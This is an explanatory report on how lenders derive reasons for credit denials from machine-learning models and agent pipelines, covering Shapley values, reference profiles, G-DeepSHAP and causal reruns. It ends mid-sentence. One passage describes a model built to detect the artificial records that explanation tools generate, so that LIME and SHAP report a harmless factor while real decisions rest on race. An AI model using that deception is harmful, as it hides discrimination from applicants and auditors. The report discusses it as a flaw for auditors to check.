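Lenders have long used scorecards, which divide each factor into ranges and award points for the range an applicant falls in. The lender adds up the points and denies anyone below a pass mark. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how developers set the points. They start with a range's "weight of evidence", which measures how common that range is among past borrowers who defaulted compared with those who didn't. A statistical model then determines how heavily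 each factor counts. Someone who uses 85% of her credit limits gets the same weight of evidence for it whether she has fifteen years of clean payments or two years with several late ones. Scoring each factor independently of the others is crude, but it makes scorecards easy to explain.

The CFPB's comment 5 describes two ways to pick reasons from such a system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The near-pass comparison uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, while the all-applicant comparison uses the average for everyone who applied.

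Suppose a scorecard has five factors and a pass mark of 180 points. "Utilization" is the share of the applicant's credit limits that she is using, and "inquiries" are lenders' recent checks of her credit report.

| Factor | Applicant | Near-pass average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Utilization | 25 | 45 | 20 | 48 | 23 |
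| Length of history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 30 | 32 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| Time in job | 20 | 25 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| Total | 130 | 182 | 52 | 222 | 92 |

If the notice gives two reasons, they are utilization and payment history under the near-pass comparison, and payment history and length of history under the all-applicant comparison. Utilization falls from first place to third because its shortfall barely changes while the other two grow much more. Those two grow because people who only just pass also tend to have short histories and some late payments.

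Both lists are accurate. The near-pass comparison shows what separated this applicant from people who narrowly got credit, while the all-applicant comparison shows where she is weakest relative to everyone who applies. She can pay down a card much faster than she can lengthen her credit history, so she would probably prefer to hear about utilization. In this example, a notice with four reasons would list the same factors under either comparison, leaving out only inquiries. But most modern models use far more than five factors, so even a four-reason notice omits many of them.

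Comment 5 also allows any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. It doesn't specify how similar the results must be, or whether they must match for each applicant or only on average. Lenders that use machine-learning models depend on this clause because such models don't award separate points to compare.

### Dividing a score that isn't a simple sum

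In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. High utilization might matter a lot for an applicant with recent late payments but very little for one without them. If the two factors together lead to a denial, the lender needs a rule for deciding how much of it to attribute to each.

The usual rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a game among players who earned them together. To apply it to a denial, the lender starts with the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the denied applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each switch. The change from switching utilization may depend on which factors have already switched. The lender therefore repeats the exercise for every possible order and takes each factor's average change. For factor k,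 the formula is:

φ(k) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + k) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors that doesn't include k, and s is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the denied applicant's values and the rest have the approved applicant's. v(S + k) is the output when k also has the denied applicant's value. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set.

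The fraction in the formula is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. With three factors there are six orders. Factor k comes first in two of them and last in two, so its effect gets a weight of 1/3 in each of those positions. In the remaining two orders it comes second, once after each of the other factors, so its effect in each case gets a weight of 1/6.

The shares always add up to the whole difference between the two profiles:

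φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n) = v(all factors) − v(no factors)

This holds because the switches in any order turn the approved profile into the denied one, so their effects sum to the full difference, and averaging over orders doesn't change that sum. On a scorecard, the order makes no difference. If the lender compares the applicant with near-pass applicants and averages the results, each factor's Shapley value equals its shortfall in the near-pass comparison. This gives lenders a good argument that the Shapley value extends comment 5 to models that don't add up points.

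Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its share in the output. SHAP, a popular one from 2017, is based on Shapley values and usually fills in the missing factors from a sample of past records. LIME, from 2016, varies the applicant's record, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, and treats the formula's coefficients as the importance of each factor.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

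Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo adapted the Shapley value to credit notices, and the bank later applied for a patent. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, rejected LIME for this purpose because its linear formula may fit badly when the denied and approved applicants are far apart. They used a version called Baseline Shapley, which works as follows:

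1. The lender chooses a reference profile, the approved applicant or set of values with which to compare the denied person.
2. It groups closely related inputs into factors, for example by combining several measures of late payment.
3. It creates every possible mixture of the two profiles, with some factors from the applicant and the rest from the reference, and runs the model on each. Five factors give 32 mixtures.
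4. It computes each factor's Shapley value from the outputs.
5. It names the factors with the largest values in the notice.

The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Credit models typically combine effects on this scale.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers, with a rule that denied anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 25%. Their reference profile used the 75th percentile of each input and had a predicted chance of 1.6%. One denied applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%, a difference of 3.24 in log-odds from the reference. The time since her first credit product accounted for 59% of that difference and inquiries for 36%, so these are the obvious reasons to give in a notice.

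A second applicant, with a predicted chance of 85.8%, shows why grouping matters. When the researchers treated every input separately, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts recently past due (1.85) and the total amount past due (1.71), followed by the age of her credit (1.57). A notice with two reasons would therefore have listed her late payments twice. After grouping, late payments contributed 4.48 and credit age 1.79, so the notice would have listed both.

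### When definitions of faithfulness disagree

A lender can check whether its reasons are faithful with several tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which gave conflicting results for the applicant with two grounds for denial. Shanklin and colleagues compared these two with a third, infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation's numbers predict the changes in the score when someone alters the inputs. They built a model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 for the case in question. Switching off the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then scored three explanations, each ranking two inputs as the most important.

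| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The explanation that names inputs 3 and 4 omits the input with by far the largest individual effect, yet it scores best on comprehensiveness because switching off 3 and 4 together lowers the model's score by 19. If a software company advertises a high faithfulness score, the lender should ask which test produced it.

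Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to convey about the model. They prove that the Wells Fargo procedure picks the most faithful notice of a given length under one definition of faithfulness, but object that this definition may not suit the people who receive the notices.

They give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. When the factors are switched one at a time, whichever of the two joint factors switches last is credited with the full 4 and the other with nothing, so each averages 2 across all orders. A two-reason notice would therefore name late payments and inquiries. But correcting utilization alone would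 lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by how much each correction would achieve on its own fails when a model imposes a penalty if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, although together they may be the main reason for the denial. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule. A lender can at least make both lists with little extra computation, because the mixtures it runs for the Shapley calculation already include every single-factor correction. When the lists differ, someone should review the case before the notice goes out.

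### Choosing the reference profile

The Shapley value divides the difference between the applicant and the reference profile, so the lender's choice of reference determines what the reasons explain. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the 25% cutoff corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The first applicant was at −0.88 and the reference profile at −4.12. She missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure explained a difference of 3.24, about fifteen times as large. Most of that difference was between a borderline applicant and an excellent one, which had nothing to do with whether she qualified.

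Nair and colleagues did not insist on this reference and also discussed using median values or the closest profile that would have been approved. They worried, though, that a reference that changes from person to person would be hard to explain to customers. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favors a reference near the approval boundary, because a notice should explain why the lender denied someone instead of approving her, and because Congress intended notices partly to show applicants where they fell short. They also cite comment 5's near-pass comparison, but this is a weaker argument because comment 5 equally allows a comparison with all applicants.

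The choice of references can change the reasons even when all the references are near the boundary. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a lender that denied the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each denied applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose these 50 either at random or by taking the people whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The top reason differed between the two methods for 32% of denied applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, which the researchers knew because they had written it, changed the top reason for only about 7%.

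The applicant they describe in detail had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Compared with the randomly chosen group, which also used 53% on average, card debt contributed nothing to the denial and late payments contributed 1.87. Everyone in the similar group had late payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, card debt contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large, but it shows how one applicant could truthfully be given either reason.

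The random group is easier to defend legally because it is closer to the wording of comment 5. The similar group may be more helpful, since it shows the applicant how people with the same late payments got approved. However, if a third of the top reasons differed from those in the near-pass comparison, the lender would find it hard to call the results "substantially similar". A lender should commit to one group in advance. Otherwise it could try several and send the reason least likely to cause a complaint.

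The same applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, but in the comparison with the random group, length of history was the second-largest contributor to the denial. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made older credit files riskier for people with high utilization, to see whether their methods would detect it. A notice that read "length of credit history" would have been faithful to the model, and Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say whether the history was too long or too short. But the applicant would almost certainly have read it as "too short". Nair and colleagues wanted to rule out such cases by requiring credit models to be monotone, meaning a factor can push the predicted risk only in the direction experts expect.

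### Applicants who couldn't exist

Mixing two profiles can produce a record that no real person could have. Suppose the applicant owes $5,000 on a $10,000 limit, so her utilization is 50%, and the reference profile's utilization is 20%. If the lender switches only utilization, the model receives a record with a $5,000 balance, a $10,000 limit and 20% utilization. Its training data contained no such records, so its output may be meaningless.

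Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching balance, limit and utilization together. In their simulation, the model was about as accurate on the resulting mixtures as on real denied applicants, but they didn't check whether the combinations across groups were plausible. Grouping also leaves the lender to decide what to write, because a large contribution from "card debt" could come from a high balance or a low limit.

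Artificial records also make deception possible. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognizes them and treats them differently from real applications. For example, the model could base real decisions on race but use a harmless factor for artificial records, so an explanation tool would report the harmless factor. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this against both LIME and SHAP in 2020. The trick would not work against an auditor who compares the outcomes of real applicants, because that check doesn't depend on artificial records.

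### Reasons that change between runs, tools and models

Even an honest lender can get different reasons for the same decision by running an explanation method twice. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan denial from a German credit dataset. On the first run, SHAP's top three factors were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On the second run, with the same model and applicant, the top three were instead savings, checking account status and credit history.

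The main cause is that exact Shapley values take too long to compute when there are many inputs, so SHAP estimates them from random samples. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background records, the number SHAP's tutorials commonly use, and found the problem across several datasets and types of model, including in cases where the model was very confident. Summarizing the background data into clusters made the results more consistent, but sometimes moved them far from the results for the full data. A lender could fix the random seed so that every run matches, but the list of reasons would still be arbitrary. The Wells Fargo procedure avoids this problem because, with a fixed reference profile and a handful of factors, the lender can run every mixture.

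Different tools also disagree. On one set of credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them in quite different orders. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature, home ownership, eleventh. These rankings were for the model as a whole, so they don't show how often individual applicants would get different reasons. But the order matters for a notice that lists the top four factors.

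Retraining the model can change the reasons too. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely mostly on income and an equally good one mostly on the ratio. A single ranking faithful to both models would have to put income both above and below the ratio.

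To see how this affects notices, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on 10,000 simulated loan applications. The models differed only in their random seeds. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used. The data included five correlated kinds of income, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus. A lender that grouped these under "income" would give the same reason in both cases, so grouping probably removes much of the problem.

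Caraker and colleagues instead recommend averaging the attributions of many models. In their simulation, this made every applicant's top reason stable, with some ties between kinds of income. But averaging is poorly suited to a credit notice, because the law requires the factors that the lender actually scored. If one model made the decision, the other 24 have no bearing on it. Averaging makes sense if the lender also lets all 25 models decide together. Otherwise, it is uncomfortable that a faithful reason may depend on a random seed, but the reason is still true of the model that denied the applicant.

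Rankings are not always unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable rankings in data on 32,581 real loans, because one feature in each of the three correlated pairs was clearly more important than the other. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports a similar pattern for credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks from model to model, while those in the middle changed rank. The third and fourth reasons on a notice are therefore likely to be less dependable than the first.

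### What an attribution doesn't tell the applicant

An applicant can't rely on attributions to know what to change. If she learns that utilization contributed most to her denial, she will naturally assume that lowering it would help most, but it may not help at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the total and which treat each input separately when the inputs don't interact. For flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only these shares can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. An input with a share of zero may still have a strong effect.

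The reason is that the shares must account for the whole distance to the reference, so they depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant, which may be quite unlike its behavior close to her. The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. A lender that wants to tell someone that lower utilization would help should test that directly. A monotone model also helps, because the direction of the effect is known from the start.

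An attribution doesn't show how much a factor reveals about risk, either. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, card debt accounted for an average of 0.42 of the score difference between denied and near-pass applicants. But once the rest of the record was known, card debt added only 0.19 to the evidence that a denied applicant would default. Late payments and inquiries can already reveal much of the same financial stress. The attribution correctly describes what lowered the score, but no list of reasons can establish whether the lender is justified in giving card debt that much weight.

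### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders buy their explanation software, and the most thorough public comparison of it is more than three years old. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies and several free ones for the US nonprofit FinRegLab. The companies were Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the project.

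Every company had to explain the same four credit models, which ranged from a simple statistical formula to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four companies also supplied models of their own. The researchers trained the shared models on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of US consumers. The bureau hid the descriptions of some inputs, so the companies couldn't use their knowledge of lending as fully as they would with a real client.

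The researchers judged the tools on three qualities. Fidelity meant reliably identifying the features related to a particular decision, and consistency meant that different tools identified the same ones. Usability meant giving people information they could act on, for instance to improve an applicant's chances of approval. Some tools found relevant information about the models for credit notices and for the study's other two subjects, discrimination and risk management. But no tool or approach was best at everything, and Blattner and colleagues stressed that the results also depend on how the lender sets up and monitors the software.

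Consistency between tools is an imperfect measure of quality. Two tools that use the same unsuitable reference profile will give consistent reasons, but those reasons may not help the applicant. A lender learns more by testing a tool on a model it already understands, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with their simulation, and checking whether the tool finds the factors that lowered the score.

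## Tracing reasons back through a chain of models

In a pipeline, some of a model's inputs are other models' outputs. A bank might decide on loans with a model that uses a credit firm's risk score and a few of the bank's own facts, such as the applicant's debts. If the bank computes Shapley values for that model alone, the top reason for a denial may be "credit score", which gives the applicant nothing to check or correct. The bank has to work out how much the score counted in the denial and how much each fact behind the score contributed to it, because the CFPB's comment 9 doesn't let the bank just attach the credit firm's list of what lowered the score.

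Chen, Lundberg and Lee proposed G-DeepSHAP, a method for tracing reasons back through a chain of models, in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022). Earlier versions appeared as a workshop paper and a 2021 preprint. G-DeepSHAP adapts a technique for explaining a single neural network layer by layer. Its core is a formula called the generalized rescale rule.

### The rescale rule

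The calculation starts at the end of the chain. The bank compares the applicant with a reference profile and computes each input's share of the difference in the final score. If an input came from an earlier model, the rule divides its share among that model's own inputs, in proportion to how much each of them changed the earlier model's output. This step repeats until only the original facts about the applicant are left. In symbols:

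ψₖ = φₖ

ψᵢ = φᵢ × [ ψᵢ₊₁ ÷ ( fᵢ(applicant) − fᵢ(reference) ) ], for i = k − 1, …, 1

The models run in order from 1 to k, and fᵢ is model i's output once models 1 through i have run. The list φᵢ gives the share of the change in model i's output attributed to each of its inputs, and ψᵢ gives the share of the change in the final score attributed to each of those inputs. The expression in square brackets converts a change in model i's output into a change in the final score. If model i's output is the same for both profiles, the rule sets this expression to zero.

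Suppose the bank's risk score is 3C + D, where C is the credit firm's risk score, D is the applicant's debt ratio, and higher numbers are worse. The reference profile has a C of 0.2 and a D of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.9. The applicant has a C of 0.7 and a D of 0.5, which gives 2.6. C accounts for 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of the 1.7 difference, and D accounts for the other 0.2.

The credit firm now explains its own change of 0.5. Late payments added 0.30 and a short credit history added 0.25, while inquiries subtracted 0.05. The exchange rate is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3.

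| Factor | Share of the change in C | Share of the change in the bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Short history | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Inquiries | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Debt ratio | | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.70 |

With tracing, a notice with two reasons lists late payments and short history instead of the credit score and the debt ratio.

The shares still add up to 1.7, and Chen and colleagues prove that the rule always preserves the total. The shares of an earlier model's inputs add up to the change in its output, so multiplying them by the exchange rate gives exactly the amount to be divided. If two earlier models both use inquiries, the rule adds the contributions that inquiries made through each.

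### Passing shares between firms

The bank didn't need the credit firm's formula for this. It sent the credit firm one number, 1.5, and the firm multiplied its shares by 3 and sent back the results. Chen and colleagues designed the method partly for this situation, because firms that sell scores won't share their models. Each firm can also use whatever attribution method suits its model, as long as the shares add up to the full difference.

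Both firms have to cooperate and use the same reference people. If the bank compares applicants with people who narrowly got a loan, only the bank knows who those people are, but the credit firm must look up their records too. Chen and colleagues averaged over many reference people instead of one, and found that results became consistent with about 1,000. The exchange rate usually differs between reference people, so the bank has to send a separate share for each. A single averaged number is enough only if the bank's model is a weighted sum, as in the example.

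The exchange protects the models less than it may seem to. The credit firm knows that C changed by 0.5, so when it receives 1.5 it learns that the bank multiplies its score by 3. After thousands of applicants, each firm could infer a lot about the other's model.

The bank can check that the shares it gets back add up to 1.5, but without access to the credit model it has to trust the split between late payments and short history. An Austrian court suspected that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK was untrue, which shows why a bank might want a contractual right to audit that split.

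### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule divides shares in proportion, which is accurate when the next model responds evenly to every change in the score. Many lenders use cutoffs instead. Suppose the three factors add up to the change in C, and the next component receives only the label "high risk", which applies when C is 0.6 or more. Only the applicant, at 0.7, gets the label, since the reference profile is at 0.2.

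| Factor | Rescale rule | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60% | 50% |
| Short history | 50% | 50% |
| Inquiries | −10% | 0% |

Late payments alone would bring C to 0.50 and a short history alone to 0.45, so neither is enough for the label. Together they bring it to 0.75, and they are equally necessary, so each gets half. Inquiries lower C by 0.05, but this doesn't take it across the cutoff for any combination of the other two factors. The rule ranks late payments first only because they moved C further.

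That error is small and would not change a notice that lists two reasons. It can be far larger when the reference person is close to the cutoff. Suppose the reference person has a C of 0.59 and the applicant has 0.61, because late payments raised hers by 0.30 and a long history lowered it by 0.28. The difference of 0.02 produces the entire change in label, so the rule assigns 1,500% of that change to late payments and −1,400% to the long history, when the exact values are 100% and 0%. In an average over many reference people, this one comparison could outweigh a dozen ordinary ones. This is a problem for credit notices because there are good reasons to compare denied applicants with people near the cutoff.

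Changes that cancel out cause the opposite problem. Suppose that at the bank that uses 3C + D, late payments raise an applicant's C by 0.15 and a long history lowers it by 0.15. Her C is then the same as the reference's, so the exchange rate is zero and the rule gives both factors a share of zero, although the exact shares are 0.45 and −0.45. If the bank denies her mainly because of her debt ratio, the notice won't mention late payments, even though her risk score would have been 0.45 lower without them. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values when every model is a weighted sum, but their proof divides by the change in C, so it doesn't cover this case. An applicant's C will seldom match the reference's exactly if it is a detailed score, but it often will if it is a label such as "high risk", because many different records get the same label.

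These examples also show that the reasons can depend on how a lender divides up its software, even when every applicant would get the same decision either way. If the credit firm built the cutoff into its own model and computed exact Shapley values, late payments and short history would get 50% each. When the cutoff is in a separate component, the rule gives them 60% and 50%.

### The home-equity experiment

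Chen and colleagues tested the method on applications for home equity lines of credit, a type of loan secured on a house. The data came from real homeowners and recorded whether they repaid within two years. The credit scoring company FICO had published it for a contest on explaining models. The researchers removed one column, an outside risk estimate, because nobody could see how it was produced, which left 22 features.

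They then simulated three firms. A "fraud" model received three features about how long ago the applicant had opened accounts and how many were recent. A "credit" model received nine, mostly about late payments. The bank's model used the other ten features and the scores from the first two models. All three learned to predict repayment, so the "fraud" model didn't predict fraud. Given one applicant who repaid and one who didn't, the bank's model ranked the pair correctly about 68% of the time.

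When the researchers explained only the bank's model, the fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs. Tracing replaced these scores with facts about the applicant. The fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last missed payment.

For the second of these, a low number of months pointed toward good repayment, although it should mean a recent missed payment. This is probably because FICO's data uses negative codes for people with no missed payments. Tracing identifies the column that the model used, but someone still has to know what its values mean before turning it into a reason.

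To test accuracy, the researchers replaced the five features the method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved, for 1,000 applicants and 100 reference people. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that need access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also much more accurate than LIME. But this test measures whether the top five features matter as a group, on average. A credit notice depends on which features come first for one applicant, and two methods can move the prediction equally far while ranking that applicant's features differently.

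Chen and colleagues suggest using the method to debug models and find scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to compute exact values or use models that people can understand directly, although they consider neither feasible when separate firms own the models. A lender that owns its whole chain of scoring models therefore has little reason to use the rule. Computing exact values for 22 features would take about 4.2 million mixtures per reference person, but grouping the features into ten factors, as in the Wells Fargo procedure, would reduce that to 1,024.

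### Why the chain stops at an agent

At each step, the rule subtracts the reference's output from the applicant's. This works for numbers such as 0.7 and 0.2, but not for two memos. If the underwriter reads "limited capacity to absorb the monthly payment" in one file and "stable earnings" in another, there is no numerical difference to divide among the inputs.

An agent that chooses its own tools may order a second credit report for the applicant but not for the reference person, so only one side of the comparison includes that input. An agent that works in a loop may take four steps on one file and nine on another, so the two files haven't been through the same series of models. An agent may also give different answers when run twice on the same file, so part of the difference between two people's results may be due to chance.

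*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between a fixed mapping from input to output and a trajectory of states, actions and observations. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked the features consistently, with a correlation of 0.86. On two sets of agent tasks, the methods could show which kinds of behavior tended to go with success overall, but they could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run, which is the kind of answer a denied applicant needs.

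Explaining each agent separately doesn't solve this problem. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, notes that one agent's "feature" may be a signal from another agent. The top reason for the underwriter's recommendation could then be "the intake agent's memo", which is no more useful to the applicant than "credit score".

Slany, Amling and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, call a version of this the explanation paradox. In their system for financial audits, two statistical models each produce a prediction with feature attributions, and a language model writes a text comparing them. Each part has an explanation, but a reader can't tell how much each part contributed to the text. The researchers removed one model's results at a time, had the language model write the text again, and scored how much the wording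 changed. In tests on 100 companies, removing relevant material changed the text more, but the scores weren't additive. Results about the wider industry tended to get lower scores, even when the researchers instructed the language model to focus on them.

For loan decisions, a lender should measure whether the decision changes rather than how much the wording changes. "Income is sufficient, approve" and "income is insufficient, deny" use nearly the same words, while two denials can be worded very differently.

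### Running the whole pipeline on altered files

The obvious substitute is to treat the entire pipeline as one function. The lender changes facts in the application, runs every component again and records the decision. The number of agents and the messages between them don't matter, because the lender looks only at the application and the decision.

The number of runs rises quickly. If the lender runs each of the 32 mixtures for five factors 20 times to allow for random variation, one denial takes 640 runs. At three minutes a run, roughly what TD reports for its mortgage agents, that is 32 hours of processing, though the lender could do many runs at once. Even then, each factor's share would have a standard error of up to five percentage points. If one factor's true share were five points larger than another's, the test could put them in the wrong order up to one time in five.

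Changing one factor at a time is much cheaper, at about 120 runs, but it fails when two grounds would each produce the denial.

Altered files can also set off the pipeline's checks. If the lender changes the income on the payslip but not the deposits on the bank statement, the documents contradict each other, and an agent that looks for discrepancies may treat the file as forged. The lender would then mistake the effect of a suspected forgery for the effect of income. To avoid this, the lender has to change every document that mentions the fact, which is far more work than changing a number in a table.

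For the applicant whose payslip the intake agent misread, rerunning the pipeline could turn the denial into an approval. If the agent misreads that payslip only once in 20 attempts, it will read $3,200 in nearly all the reruns, and she will be approved. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), which concerns a pipeline that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, notes more generally that a component with its own randomness may decide differently on a rerun. These approvals are useful to the lender because they suggest that the original denial was a fluke. But to learn why the original run ended in a denial, the lender has to keep the recorded reading of $2,300 fixed.

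If the agent misreads the payslip every time, the test will probably give "income" as the main reason, since a profile with a higher income gets approved. Attribution can only divide the outcome among the listed factors, so the test would reveal the misreading only if the lender had included a factor like "a clearer copy of the payslip".

### Experiments with language models and agents

Researchers have begun to test input attribution on language models, mostly on problems much smaller than a loan pipeline. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined what happens to Shapley values when a model's answers vary. The calculation uses most mixtures several times, adding the result in one place and subtracting it in another. If the model answers afresh each time, the two results may not cancel, and the shares may not add up to the total. Storing the first answer for each mixture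 and reusing it ensures that they do. It also cuts the number of calls for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look less random than it is.

They also tried a shortcut that varies only a few neighboring features at a time. With ten features in groups of three, this takes about 64 calls. However, two features that matter equally can get different shares depending on where they appear in the list. A lender using this shortcut might give an applicant different reasons depending on whether her file listed income or debts first. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 mini made each diagnosis in a single call from a list of four to ten symptoms, so the results don't show how the methods would perform on a chain of agents.

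In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) search an agent's whole history for what led to an action. They reveal the history to the model one step at a time and measure how likely the model is to take that action after each step. They treat the step that raises this likelihood most as the most likely source of the action. They then score each sentence in that step by how much the likelihood falls when they remove the sentence, and by how well the sentence supports the action by itself.

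In one case, an agent instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. An explanation like that would be very useful in a loan file. Across eight histories the researchers constructed, the sentence the method ranked highest was one that human annotators had also picked in 94% of cases. But the annotators chose the sentences that seemed most likely to have caused the action, so agreement with them tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The method also needs the model's probabilities for a given piece of text, which a lender that rents its model may not be able to get.

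Results on a larger collection were much weaker. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team at Huawei, assembled 1,351 agent histories and had a language model label the main cause of each action, with human review. The step-by-step approach ranked that cause first in 36.9% of cases overall, but the rate was 62.1% when the agent was carrying out an ordinary task and 15.4% when it had refused an unsafe request. The team also tried removing one step at a time. This was right in only 37.2% of the ordinary tasks, but it did better on harmful actions, finding the labeled cause in about 60% of those from one of the three sources, compared with 35% for the step-by-step approach. A lender wouldn't know in advance which approach to rely on for a denial.

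*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools to estimate each tool's Shapley value. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it attributes a decision to a tool, such as the fraud check, rather than to a fact about the applicant.

None of these experiments traced a decision about a person through several agents to that person's own data. A lender that needs such reasons today could combine the approaches. If its underwriter receives four fixed fields, such as income, debts, a credit score and a fraud score, the lender can run that agent alone on the 16 possible mixtures and measure how often each leads to a denial. With stored answers, the four shares add up, so the lender can use the rescale rule to pass the credit score's share to the credit firm and the fraud score's share to the fraud firm. At 20 runs per mixture, this method takes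 320 runs of one agent instead of 640 of the whole pipeline. The rule would still produce errors, which could be large if the agent treats a score of 600 as a cutoff. The lender would also have to stop the underwriter from reading free-text memos, because the four fields would not include what it learned from them.

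## Finding which component decided by rerunning the case

Changing an applicant's file and rerunning the whole pipeline can show which facts mattered, but not which component turned them into a denial. US lenders need to know which component did, because the CFPB's comment 7 ties the reasons in a notice to the component the applicant failed. The natural test is to switch a component off, rerun the case and see whether the decision changes. *Who Makes the Decision?*, the November 2026 study of a pipeline that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, develops this test into a full procedure. The procedure requires a trace, the stored record of what each component received and produced, and the ability to replace one component's output and run the rest.

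### Setting up the reruns

The researchers first name the outcome they want to explain. "Denied" and "sent to an employee" are separate outcomes, and a component can decide one without affecting the other. If a document check refers every blurry payslip to an employee who approves nearly all of them, the check decides who gets a human review but rarely who gets a loan.

Each component then needs a null policy, the stand-in output that the rest of the pipeline receives when the component is off. The stand-in must be an output the component could validly produce, or the rest of the pipeline won't run. In the cryptocurrency study, a language model that is off gives no verdict, a check that is off lets everything through, and a rule that is off never fires. The researchers set these stand-ins before calculating anything, which makes it harder to choose them to suit the result.

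Next, the researchers have the information-gathering agents collect evidence once, and they use the same evidence in every rerun. Otherwise two runs might end differently only because an agent had looked up something new. The researchers then work out the outcome for every combination of components switched on or off, sampling several answers from any component whose answers vary.

Engineers more often use ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the average change in accuracy over many cases. A fraud rule that changes 2% of a lender's decisions would look unimportant in an ablation, but it may be the whole explanation for the applicants it affects.

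### When two components would each have denied

A component is a but-for cause of a decision if replacing its output with the null changes the decision while the other components keep their recorded outputs. In the original invented case, the underwriter is a but-for cause of the denial because the applicant's fraud score was low and nothing else would have stopped her loan.

In the version where her fraud score is 0.93, the underwriter also recommends denial because of the misread income. Suppose the lender's software denies an application if either the underwriter or the override calls for it. Neither is a but-for cause, because she would still have been denied without it, but together they caused the denial. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning strikes just as an arsonist drops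 a match and either would have been enough to start the fire.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution was, roughly, to count a component as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other components. Further conditions exclude cases where the change itself creates the effect. If the override is off, the denial depends on the underwriter, so the underwriter is a cause. By the same reasoning, the override is also a cause.

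Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number:

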